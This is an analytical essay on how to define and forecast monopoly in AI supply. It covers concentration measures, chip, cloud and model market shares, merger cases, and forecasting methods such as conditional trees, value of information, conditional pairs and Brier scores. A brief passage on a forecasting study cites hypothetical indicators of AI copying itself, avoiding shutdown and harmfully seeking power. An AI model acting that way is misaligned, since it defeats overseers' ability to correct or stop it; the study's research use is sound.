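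The HHI thresholds for mergers are a poor definition of monopoly, because they are meant to stop mergers long before a monopoly exists. A market with five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000, so a forecaster who took "highly concentrated" to mean "monopolised" could claim to have correctly predicted a monopoly there. The level of the HHI may not be very accurate even as a warning. Wohlleben (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, tested the thresholds on simulated mergers and found that the 2023 version missed fewer harmful mergers but flagged far more harmless ones. A rule based only on the change in the HHI might have done better.

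Stricter guidelines do not necessarily lead to stricter enforcement. In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, Snyder (2026) argues that the guidelines gave the authorities new grounds for challenging technology mergers, including series of small purchases, but subtitles the paper "A Null Result". A forecaster should not assume that a merger above the thresholds will fail.

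### What other measures add

| Measure | What it can reveal | What an analyst using it alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | How unequal all the firms' shares are | Shared ownership, agreements between rivals, and who could enter |
| Leader's share | How close one firm is to supplying everyone | Whether the rest belongs to one strong rival or many weak ones |
| Profit margin | Whether a firm can charge well above its costs | A firm that sells at a loss to drive out rivals, or wastes its profits |
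| Entry and exit | Whether newcomers can replace firms that leave | Newcomers too small to matter, and rivals that would enter if prices rose |
| Switching costs | How far a supplier could exploit existing customers | Competition for customers who have not yet chosen |

An HHI of 3,000 could describe the four firms above, or a single firm with nearly 55 per cent and hundreds of tiny competitors. The second market is much closer to monopoly, so an analyst interested in a single winner should look at the leader's share first. Rivals' sizes also matter, because one rival with 45 per cent is more likely to restrain a leader with 55 per cent than nine rivals with 5 per cent each are.

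Both measures also treat firms as independent. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic. Developers might also agree to limit what they build, which could reduce competition without changing anyone's market share. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law to agree on such limits.

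Profit margins come closer to measuring power over customers. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia kept about 71 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of its products. A margin that high suggests strong market power, though some of it pays for research. Among model developers, the company with by far the most chatbot users has been losing money, which suggests that it lacks such power.

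A forecaster also needs to know whether to expect AI firms to become more or less profitable as the market concentrates. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a growth model to study how governments could share the gains from AI, and in that model concentration makes AI profits larger. Turegeldinova and colleagues instead find that as AI improves, the number of firms, prices and margins all fall, until even two firms cannot both cover their fixed costs. Thin margins and falling prices therefore do not rule out an approaching monopoly.

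Switching costs are easiest to see in cloud computing. The CMA's investigation, completed in July 2025, found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed supplier each year. A low rate might only mean that customers are satisfied, so the CMA also examined the fees for moving data out and the work of rebuilding software on another company's system. For AI models, researchers could ask a sample of companies to move one working system to a rival supplier's model, and record the staff hours and any loss in performance. Both would probably be small for a chatbot that drafts emails and much larger for an agent connected to a company's accounts and stock records.

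The measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same firm. Booking, the travel company, tried to buy eTraveli, an online travel agency that sold mainly flights. Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli* (2026) puts Booking's share of online hotel agency services in Europe at 60 to 70 per cent, so the market was already close to monopoly as measured by the leader's share. But the purchase would have increased that share by less than one percentage point, according to the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026).

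Under the American formula, a small difference in the added share could change a verdict based on the increase in HHI. If Booking had a 65 per cent share, adding 1 percentage point would raise the HHI by 130 points, above the limit of 100, while adding half a percentage point would raise it by only 65. The European Commission blocked the deal because eTraveli would have brought Booking more hotel customers and strengthened its existing position. In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the ban, even though it found material errors in the Commission's calculation of the increase in share. The court accepted that a merger can do serious harm by preserving competition that is already weak.

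### Concentration from chips to applications

The supply of AI has several layers, and the available figures show very different degrees of concentration in them.

The chip market is the most concentrated. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $194 billion in its fiscal year to January 2026. AMD reported $16.6 billion for its data-centre business in 2025, including ordinary server processors, and Broadcom reported about $20 billion from AI products in its own fiscal year. The Nvidia and AMD figures come from the divisional results in their annual accounts, while Broadcom's is management's own breakdown of sales. Nvidia had about 84 per cent of the three companies' total. Without Broadcom, which makes chips to other companies' designs, including Google's, its share was 92 per cent. These shares are approximate because the fiscal years differ, some of the revenue comes from networking equipment,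 and the total excludes Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

Data centres are less concentrated, at least worldwide. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Those three contribute 1,410 points to the HHI. If no other company had more than 4 per cent, the rest could add at most 152, which leaves the total below the American threshold of 1,800.

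In Britain, however, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of the market. Two 30 per cent shares alone contribute 1,800 points, so any third supplier puts the British market above the threshold for high concentration. The same companies are in a highly or moderately concentrated market depending on the geographic area measured. Cloud figures also leave out the data centres that companies such as Meta build for their own use. To measure who owns the computing power, researchers would have to count installed chips and weight them by speed.

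Revenue would be the most natural measure for frontier models, but many of the published figures are unaudited. The $13 billion figure for OpenAI's 2025 revenue, for example, was the company's own forecast. Developers also often report annualised revenue, which is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, its annualised revenue in December is $24 billion, although it sold only $18 billion over the year. Comparing that figure with a rival's annual accounts would overstate the company's revenue by a third and so exaggerate its market share.

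The best-known estimate of business spending on access to language models comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In December 2025 it put Anthropic's share at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 per cent and Google's at 21 per cent, which gives an HHI of about 2,800. In January 2026, according to Similarweb, OpenAI had 65 per cent of chatbot visits, Google about 22 per cent and Anthropic around 2 per cent, which gives an HHI of about 4,700.

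Neither estimate covers the whole market. Website visits leave out phone apps and automated requests from other companies' software, while business spending leaves out consumer subscriptions. Menlo's financial interest in Anthropic may have biased the exact shares, but the gap between 40 per cent and 2 per cent is far too large for that to explain. It mostly reflects the difference between selling to programmers and running a popular website.

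Applications appear to be the most open layer. Menlo estimates that companies spent about $19 billion on AI applications in 2025, and that start-ups earned nearly twice as much of this as established software firms. But a single start-up could still dominate each kind of work. To check this, an analyst would need separate figures for fields such as legal research, programming and customer service, and many of these companies publish only unaudited annualised revenue.

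### Deals that do not reduce the number of firms

Companies have made several very large AI deals since the start of 2025, but few of them simply removed a competitor:

- Google bought the cloud-security company Wiz for $32 billion. The European Commission cleared the purchase in February 2026.
- Meta paid about $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive.
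- Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to license technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired its founder. Press reports valued the deal at about $20 billion.
- SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so two of Elon Musk's companies became one.

The Groq deal shows why counting firms can mislead. Nvidia gained the technology and leading staff of a potential rival, yet Groq still exists as a company. Such deals, which American lawyers call "reverse acqui-hires", may escape the rules that require companies to report mergers in advance. In March 2026, the FTC asked for public comments on whether to change how those rules treat them, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026).

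Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has already had to decide whether deals between AI companies count as mergers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and licensed its models. The CMA treated this as a merger but cleared it, because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so the CMA had no power to review their partnership as a merger.

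American and European authorities have mostly described risks so far. In January 2025 the FTC's staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights to share in the developers' revenue, to be consulted on important decisions and, in some cases, to have the money they invested spent on their own cloud services. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to change cloud supplier and for other start-ups to obtain computing power, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

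In December 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into Meta's rules for rival AI assistants on WhatsApp and Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Opening an investigation is not a finding against the company. Koenig (2026) reports in *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* that officials expect to complete new EU merger guidelines by the end of 2026.

None of these decisions found a monopoly in frontier models, but they suggest that a forecaster should consider who controls each company when counting suppliers. If one firm can appoint another's directors or veto its plans, the two should count as a single supplier, even if they publish separate accounts.

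### A definition of the outcome

The law offers several possible thresholds. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Article 102 Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission considers dominance "generally unlikely" below a market share of 40 per cent. According to the National Law Review, the American guidelines on mergers between a supplier and its customer treat a firm with more than 50 per cent as having monopoly power. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 per cent was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful and 33 per cent was certainly not.

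A forecast that one firm will make nearly all the sales needs a threshold near the top of this range. One defensible definition of monopoly in the supply of AI is that a single firm and all the companies it controls together receive more than 70 per cent of world revenue from frontier models in each of three consecutive calendar years. Such a firm sells more than twice as much as all its competitors combined. At exactly 70 per cent, the HHI would be at least 4,900, and it would be 5,800 if a single rival had the rest.

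Requiring three years keeps a short lead from counting. First place among models has changed hands within months, and ChatGPT's share of visits fell by more than 20 percentage points in one year. "Frontier" has to include more than the best model, or its maker would have 100 per cent of the market by definition. A reasonable rule would include every model that does an agreed set of paid tasks at least as well as the best model of a year earlier. The same definition of monopoly works for an industry that uses AI, such as insurance, if the industry's sales in one country replace world revenue from models.

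The threshold is useful only if a real market can reach it, and Nvidia shows that one can. On the same rough comparison with AMD and Broadcom, Nvidia's share was about 82 per cent in each of the two fiscal years before the latest one. Suppliers outside the comparison would have needed sales of about $46 billion in the latest year to bring its share down to 70 per cent. By this definition, AI chips were probably a monopoly by January 2026.

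The definition could also count a firm with little market power as a monopoly. A developer with 75 per cent of revenue might have to keep its prices close to cost because competitors could match its models within months. Requiring a high profit margin as well could exclude such firms, but companies can disguise margins more easily than revenue by moving profits between subsidiaries or spending them on growth.

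The strongest objection to measuring monopoly by revenue is that the most powerful developer might sell very little. In the argument for a runaway leader, a company uses its best AI for its own research, and it might later run its own insurers, laboratories and trading firms instead of renting the AI to competitors. Suppose one developer sells $100 billion worth of access and uses another $400 billion worth itself, while its rivals together sell $100 billion worth and use none. That developer has five-sixths of the total value but only half of the revenue, so it would not count as a monopoly under the definition.

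An analyst could value internal use at the price outsiders pay, but a company that keeps its best model to itself has no such price. Computing power is a better second measure, because large data centres are hard to hide and the chips in them have known speeds. The analyst would still need to know how companies divide their chips between customers and themselves, which private companies rarely publish. Without that information, a forecaster who uses revenue can test whether one firm will dominate the sale of AI, but not whether one firm will dominate its use.

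## Choosing early indicators

If a monopoly requires more than 70 per cent of revenue in three consecutive calendar years, a firm that crosses that line in 2031 cannot count as a monopoly before the end of 2033. Supporters and critics of the forecast can test it sooner if they agree beforehand, in writing, which events in the next few years would change their minds and by how much. Otherwise, either side could fit almost any event, such as the closure of a leading developer, to its view afterwards.

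### From interviews to questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a method for finding such events. It dealt with whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but the method would work for other distant outcomes. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

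Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that might happen by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. An event had to be at least 10 per cent likely to be considered. The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened. The interviewer usually repeated this for two later dates. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into "yes" and "no" and every path ends in a revised probability of the final outcome.

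Most of the suggestions were too vague to check, so a team of writers replaced the vague terms with ones that two observers would measure the same way. One expert, for example, had suggested an arms race in which nobody comes out clearly ahead. For companies, the writers defined "nobody clearly ahead" as the second most valuable technology company being worth at least 70 per cent as much as the most valuable one. The interviews produced 75 questions.

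### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how far learning the answer to one question is expected to move a forecast on another. Suppose a forecaster gives monopoly a probability of p and an indicator a probability of q. The forecast will become p₁ if the indicator occurs and p₀ if it does not. The size of each change is its Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the forecast stays where it was and grows as the new forecast moves away from the old one:

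KL(new, old) = new × ln(new/old) + (1 − new) × ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)).

The value of information is the average of the two divergences, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = q × KL(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × KL(p₀, p).

Suppose the forecaster gives monopoly a probability of 0.4. The indicator has a probability of 0.3 and would raise the forecast to 0.7. Its absence must then lower the forecast, because the two possible forecasts have to average 0.4:

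p₀ = (0.4 − 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.7 ≈ 0.27.

The divergence is about 0.184 if the indicator occurs and 0.036 if it does not, so

VOI ≈ 0.3 × 0.184 + 0.7 × 0.036 ≈ 0.08 nats.

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Learning for certain whether a monopoly will form would give this forecaster about 0.67 nats, so the indicator would remove about 12 per cent of the uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues report most of their results as percentages like this.

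A dramatic event can be a much less valuable indicator. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is only a 0.01 probability that a government will give one company the exclusive right to train frontier models, but would raise the forecast from 0.4 to 0.95 if it did. If it doesn't happen, the forecast falls only to about 0.394. The value of information is then 0.007 nats, less than a tenth of the ordinary indicator's, because the forecast will almost certainly change very little.

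An event that the forecaster considers almost certain has a similar problem. If its probability is 0.9, it cannot raise a forecast of 0.4 above 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, because monopoly together with the event cannot be more probable than monopoly alone. Many forecasters in the study broke this rule at first and were asked in the survey to revise their answers.

An unlikely indicator can still be valuable if the outcome is even less likely. One superforecaster gave a 0.1 per cent probability to extinction and 0.5 per cent to AI systems shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life. That second event would have raised their probability of extinction to 10 per cent. The question captured about a quarter of the maximum possible information for this person, because half of the probability of extinction came from cases in which the event happened first.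 By contrast, the exclusive licence in the monopoly example accounts for only about 2 per cent of the probability of monopoly.

### How informative the questions were

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. Thirteen questions later received a longer assessment, for which the researchers suggested about 20 minutes per question. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

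Among questions resolving by 2030, the seven from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the six from the platforms. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the average difference was even larger but not statistically significant.

The result supports asking experts what would change their minds, but the comparison was weak because the platforms' users had not chosen their questions to be informative about extinction. Even the interview questions for 2030 captured only about 1.2 per cent of the maximum information on average, so a forecaster who learned the answer to one of them would usually be almost as uncertain as before.

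The ratings of individual questions are much less reliable than the average. The question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life ranked first among the 2030 questions, mainly because of the one superforecaster who would have raised the probability of extinction a hundredfold. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probabilities of extinction between the main survey and a later one. A small expected update means little if the original probability can change that much in a few months.

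The one-minute ratings may have removed good questions too. As a check, the researchers kept one low-scoring question, chosen at random, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement. When 11 experts later rated subsets of the questions, it came second among those for 2030, but the superforecasters put it last.

All eight superforecasters thought extinction very unlikely, so the ninefold figure describes what would inform sceptics. There is also little evidence about how accurately people make conditional forecasts or forecast decades ahead. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that the method takes a lot of work.

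The question closest to monopoly asked about an AI arms race with no single winner. In the superforecasters' ratings, it ranked seventh of the eight questions for 2030, capturing 0.26 per cent of the maximum information about extinction. On average, they gave the arms race a 39 per cent chance of happening and expected it to barely change their probability of extinction. But rivalry between companies could be a very good indicator of monopoly even if it is useless as an indicator of extinction, so the low rating is not evidence against using it to forecast monopoly.

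The question would still need rewriting for that purpose. It counts as "yes" if the American and Chinese governments spend heavily on AI, the two countries collaborate less on research, and their economies are similar in size. It also counts as "yes" if private investment is very high and no technology company is dominant. The first set of conditions doesn't involve companies, so a "yes" might provide no information about them. The second set compares the two most valuable technology firms, which could be a chip designer and a phone maker that hardly compete.

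*Causal Power*, a proposal for comparing scenarios in which AI concentrates power, recommends splitting a claim whenever a reader could accept one part and reject another. Under that rule, the arms-race question should be split into several questions. McCaslin and colleagues argue for combining events, because two weak warning signs together can be a strong one. Forecasters can do both if they join events with "and" instead of "or" and also record the answer to each part.

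### Whether shared indicators narrow disagreement

An indicator may be informative to one person without reducing the disagreement between two people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023 the participants read, argued and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds.

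The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

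The indicators did little better. One of the best was expected to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. Some questions could change participants' forecasts, but these mostly differed between the groups. At least half of each group had a question that was 5 to 10 per cent as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. The concerned group's best questions were about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that had harmfully sought power.

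One question did matter to both groups: whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such finding. A good shared indicator therefore has possible outcomes that would count against each side's view.

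Much of the remaining disagreement was about what would happen long after 2030. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median date of 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450. Questions about 2030 could not test most of that difference.

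Near-term economic effects of AI were weak indicators in this study. They are likely to be better indicators of monopoly, which is itself an economic outcome, but testing this would need a separate survey.

### Indicators for AI monopoly

Suppose a believer puts the probability of a monopoly in the supply of AI by 2040 at 0.7, and a sceptic puts it at 0.2. Both think that if there will be a monopoly, the probability that competitors will be taking more than a year to match the leader's models by the end of 2030 is 0.7. If there won't be one, they put it at 0.2.

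If competitors do take that long, Bayes's rule raises the believer's forecast to 0.89 and the sceptic's to 0.47. If they do not, the forecasts fall to 0.47 and 0.09. Both forecasts move in the same direction in each case, but the more surprised person's moves further, so the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 42 in the first case and 38 in the second.

This works only because they agree about what the delay would mean. If the sceptic thought a long delay equally likely with or without a coming monopoly, the sceptic's forecast would stay at 0.2 while the believer's rose to 0.89, and the gap would grow to 69 percentage points. The institute uses a separate measure, the value of discrimination, for how much two people expect a question to reduce their disagreement. It is negative if they expect to end up further apart.

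The following list applies the method to AI monopoly. Its events and thresholds are illustrative, and its directions are inferred from the mechanisms each side proposes, not from a survey. The believer expects size to give a lasting advantage, and the sceptic expects competitors to keep catching up.

| Event by the end of 2030 | If it happens | If it does not | Does it help settle the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
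| Competitors take more than a year to match each of two successive leading models on agreed paid tasks | Believer up a little, sceptic up a lot | Believer down a lot, sceptic down a little | Yes |
| Matching the leading model within a year costs more than half of what the leader spent | Believer up a little, sceptic up a lot | Believer down a lot, sceptic down a little | Yes |
| A company that was not a leading developer in 2026 catches up with the leaders | Believer down a lot, sceptic down a little | Believer up a little, sceptic up more | Yes |
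| A year after a leading developer leaves, model prices are still above their earlier trend | Believer up a little, sceptic up a lot | Believer down a lot, sceptic down a little | Yes, but only if a developer leaves |
| Chains that adopt central AI systems can add branches without their costs per branch rising | Both up, sceptic further | Believer down a lot, sceptic down a little | Yes, especially if costs still rise |
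| The price of AI output of a given quality falls by at least half | Hardly any change for either | Both up by about the same amount | **No: both move alike** |
| Two leading developers merge, or one closes | Both up a little | Both down a little | **No: both move alike** |
| Large retailers let AI place 40 per cent of their orders without human approval | Both up, believer further | Both down, believer further | **No: the gap may widen** |

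The events about chains and retailers concern monopoly in an industry that uses AI, and the others concern monopoly in the supply of AI. A forecaster should keep separate probabilities for the two, because an event may change one and not the other.

A one-year delay would be about twice the six-month lag that Goldstein and Salib reported, so it would surprise someone who expects fast following to continue. But the delay and the cost of catching up will probably rise or fall together, so two results in the believer's favour would be weaker evidence than two independent ones. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking superforecasters to judge all sixteen combinations of answers to four leading questions. A believer and a sceptic could do the same with two or three events from the list.

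A developer's closure should be read together with the price test. Both sides expect some developers to fail, so a closure alone is weak evidence for either. But it makes the price test possible, and the two sides predict different results for that test. The result comes a year after the closure, so it is too early on the day of the closure to say that the believers were right.

The retailers' orders show why evidence about a forecast's conditions may not help to settle an argument about the link between those conditions and monopoly. Suppose both sides give a probability of 0.3 to the conditions for monopoly in retailing, and 0.1 to a monopoly if those conditions fail. If the conditions hold, the believer gives monopoly a probability of 0.8 and the sceptic gives it 0.2. Their overall forecasts are then 0.31 and 0.13. If the spread of automatic ordering convinces both that the conditions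 have a probability of 0.6, the forecasts become 0.52 and 0.16. The gap doubles from 18 to 36 percentage points, although their disagreement about the link has not changed.

To turn the list into a test, the two sides would have to agree on a data source for each event. Each side would also have to record the probability it gives the event and its forecasts of monopoly with and without the event. They could then drop any event that, judging by these numbers, would do little to bring their forecasts closer together. The institute's experience suggests they might drop most events.

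They would also have to check later whether they had changed their minds as promised. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions have answers. *CruxBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models devise indicators, already uses observed changes in a platform's forecasts from before to after each indicator's outcome is known. If competitors caught up quickly and the believer kept their forecast at 0.7 after promising to lower it to 0.47, the sceptic could fairly ask what new evidence justified keeping it there.

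## Writing and scoring the conditional question

Two people can both put the probability of monopoly at 0.8 and mean different markets, dates and thresholds. They can avoid this by agreeing on one question with written resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether an event happened. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract. If two careful people can read the criteria differently, one will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

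### A complete question

American grocery retailing suits such a question because chains keep electronic records of their orders, prices and staff schedules, and there are enough chains of different sizes to compare their costs. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Central optimiser | In 2030, central AI systems make at least half of purchasing, pricing and scheduling decisions without local approval, by number and by value, at chains that together have more than half of American grocery sales. |
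| Reward for size | In 2030, a chain with twice another's sales can typically supply a standard basket of groceries for at least 2 per cent less, counting wages, rent and the goods themselves. |
| Outcome | One firm, with all the companies it controls, has more than 70 per cent of American grocery sales in each of three consecutive calendar years between 2031 and 2040. |
| Data | Independent auditors sample the chains' decision records and costs. For the outcome, the judges divide each firm's audited grocery sales by the official estimate of household spending on groceries. |
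| Judges | The claimant and the sceptic each name an economist, and those two choose a third. All three names go into the question, with a substitute for each. |
| Missing data | If a source disappears, the judges use the closest published replacement. If they still cannot tell whether a condition held or the outcome occurred, nobody receives a score. |

Comparing costs for the standard basket shows a large chain's savings even if it passes them all on to customers. Its prices would then be lower along with its costs, so its cost per dollar of sales might look no better than a small chain's.

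The question also resolves "no" if the conditions hold and no firm has met the 70 per cent test by the end of 2040. Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically end only in "yes" or in cancellation. "Will one firm ever dominate groceries?" has this fault because it gives no date.

Metaculus gives some important questions to a Resolution Council, a named person or group with the authority to decide the answer. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, name the mathematician Daniel Litt as the judge of whether an AI has written a number theory paper good enough for a leading journal. A judge is useful even when the criteria are precise. In the grocery question, somebody still has to decide whether a manager's approval counts if the manager approves every order without reading it.

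The rule for missing data matters most for the condition about central systems, because existing surveys of AI adoption don't record who makes each decision. Somebody would have to commission the audit, and some chains might refuse to take part. Without the rule, a claimant could treat the refusals as proof that the condition had failed.

### The same outcome without the conditions

A probability of 0.8 given the conditions sounds like strong support for the argument about AI. But if the same forecaster gives monopoly a probability of 0.75 when the conditions fail, the conditions make almost no difference. With a 0.3 probability that the conditions hold, the overall forecast is

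0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.765,

and learning that the conditions hold would raise it only to 0.8. With the 0.1 used earlier for that case, the same news would raise the forecast by 49 percentage points, from 0.31 to 0.8.

For this reason Metaculus asks conditional questions in pairs. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that a pair joins two ordinary yes-or-no questions, a "parent" for the condition and a "child" for the outcome. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent happens and another if it doesn't. The two probabilities show when people agree about how likely each event is on its own but disagree about how the events are related.

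One pair is not quite enough for the monopoly argument, because the argument has two conditions and they can fail in three ways. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities of monopoly:

| | Size brings a cost advantage | Size brings no cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Central AI systems** | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| **No central AI systems** | 0.75 | 0.05 |

If the three cases in which a condition fails are equally likely, their average is about 0.28. The pair would then be 0.8 and 0.28, which seems to support the argument even though, for this forecaster, nearly all of the difference comes from the cost advantage and AI adds only 5 percentage points. Asking for all four probabilities reveals this with little extra effort.

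### The cost of cancelled questions

When the parent question resolves, Metaculus annuls the conditional question that assumed the opposite outcome, and nobody receives a score for it. Metaculus instead resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are too unclear to determine the answer.

A pair that Metaculus used to introduce the feature shows how annulment leaves a forecast unscored. The parent question was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5 per cent market share by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. In early 2023 forecasters gave Alphabet's fall a 56 per cent chance if Bing reached 5 per cent and a 44 per cent chance if it did not. The answer to both questions was no (Metaculus, *Will Bing's search engine market share be at least 5% in March*, 2023; Metaculus, *Will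 Alphabet’s (GOOG) market capitalisation fall below $1 Trillion by 2025?*, 2023). The 44 per cent forecast can therefore be scored, but the 56 per cent forecast cannot, because Bing did not reach 5 per cent.

If the conditions for monopoly have a probability of 0.3, the forecast of what happens when they hold goes unscored 70 per cent of the time. In those cases only the forecast for when the conditions fail is scored, and that score is little evidence of whether the conditions lead to monopoly. Suppose a claimant puts the probability of monopoly at 0.8 with the conditions and 0.1 without them, while a sceptic puts it at 0.2 and 0.1. If the conditions fail and no monopoly comes, both get the same excellent score, which does not help settle their disagreement.

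Asking about more industries makes it more likely that the link will be scored at least once. With ten independent industries, each with a 0.3 probability of meeting the conditions, the forecaster can expect about three scores and has only a 3 per cent chance of getting none. Lowering the thresholds would also make annulment less common. But a question about chains that hand a tenth of their decisions to central AI tests a weaker version of the argument, and a claimant could fairly say that a tenth was too little.

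### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)².

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score.

| Probability given to monopoly | Score if a monopoly comes | Score if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
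| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Squaring makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The reported number affects only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. A claimant who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 after reporting 0.6 and 0.28 after reporting 0.8. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when reporting what you believe gives you the best expected score.

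Annulling the question when its conditions aren't met reduces the average penalty for exaggerating, though it doesn't change the best answer. If the conditions have a probability of 0.3, a claimant who believes 0.6 but reports 0.8 loses an average of 0.012 points, compared with 0.04 if the question were always scored. A pundit might gladly accept that loss for the immediate attention a dramatic number brings.

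One score cannot show who is skilled. Suppose the true probability of monopoly under the conditions is 0.8. An expert who knows this will still score 0.64 one time in five, when no monopoly occurs, and do worse than someone who always says 0.5. Over ten independent questions like this, the expert needs at least seven monopolies to beat that person. There is a 12 per cent chance of fewer than seven, so the less skilled forecaster can still have the better score after ten questions.

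Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. On Metaculus questions that resolved in 2021, the community's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.108, and a more elaborate combination of the same forecasters' predictions scored 0.107. Neither figure means much alone, because someone who forecast only near-certain events could score almost zero, which is the best possible score. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right, and recommends comparing forecasters with each other. The claimant and the sceptic about AI monopoly should therefore answer the same questions, along with someone who uses only the past rate of monopoly in similar industries. If the claimant cannot beat that third person, the theory about AI has not improved the forecasts.

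### Live questions about AI concentration

The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) covers a much more extreme outcome than a grocery monopoly. It concerns the world economy after artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The question opened in July 2024 and should resolve by January 2036. In December 2024, the community forecast was 7 per cent, based on 54 forecasters. By July 2025 it was 3 per cent, based on 58 forecasters, with a displayed range of 1 to 14 per cent.

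These figures are more than a year old. They are also not an estimate of the link, because the condition in the title is the arrival of AGI, which could happen without central optimisers or a reward for size. A company could also monopolise frontier models, or an entire industry, without dominating the world economy. Someone who put the link at 0.8 could therefore agree with the 3 per cent figure.

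AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, has more recent estimates for related events. In June 2026 it gave a 32 per cent chance that one AI laboratory would lead in core capabilities by December 2027, and a 72 per cent chance that a new laboratory would produce a top-performing frontier model by January 2028. Forecasters apparently expect newcomers to keep reaching the frontier, which supports the case for fast following. But a lead in capabilities is not a monopoly, and AI Digest warns that its forecasts have limited precision.

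### What a conditional price can show

On a conditional prediction market, people back their forecasts with money. A trader might pay 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a grocery monopoly forms and nothing if it doesn't. If the forecast's conditions aren't met, the market cancels the trade and returns the 80 cents. The price should therefore settle near the probability traders assign to a monopoly if the conditions are met.

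The economist Robin Hanson has proposed since 1999 that governments and companies use such prices to make decisions. In *Conditional Markets*, he gives the example of a government considering whether to move troops. Traders price the chance of war if the troops move and the chance if they stay, and the government compares the two. He calls government run this way "futarchy". A competition authority could use the same method to decide whether to ban central AI systems. If a contract on monopoly cost 80 cents with the systems and 10 cents without them, the authority might conclude that a ban would prevent most monopolies.

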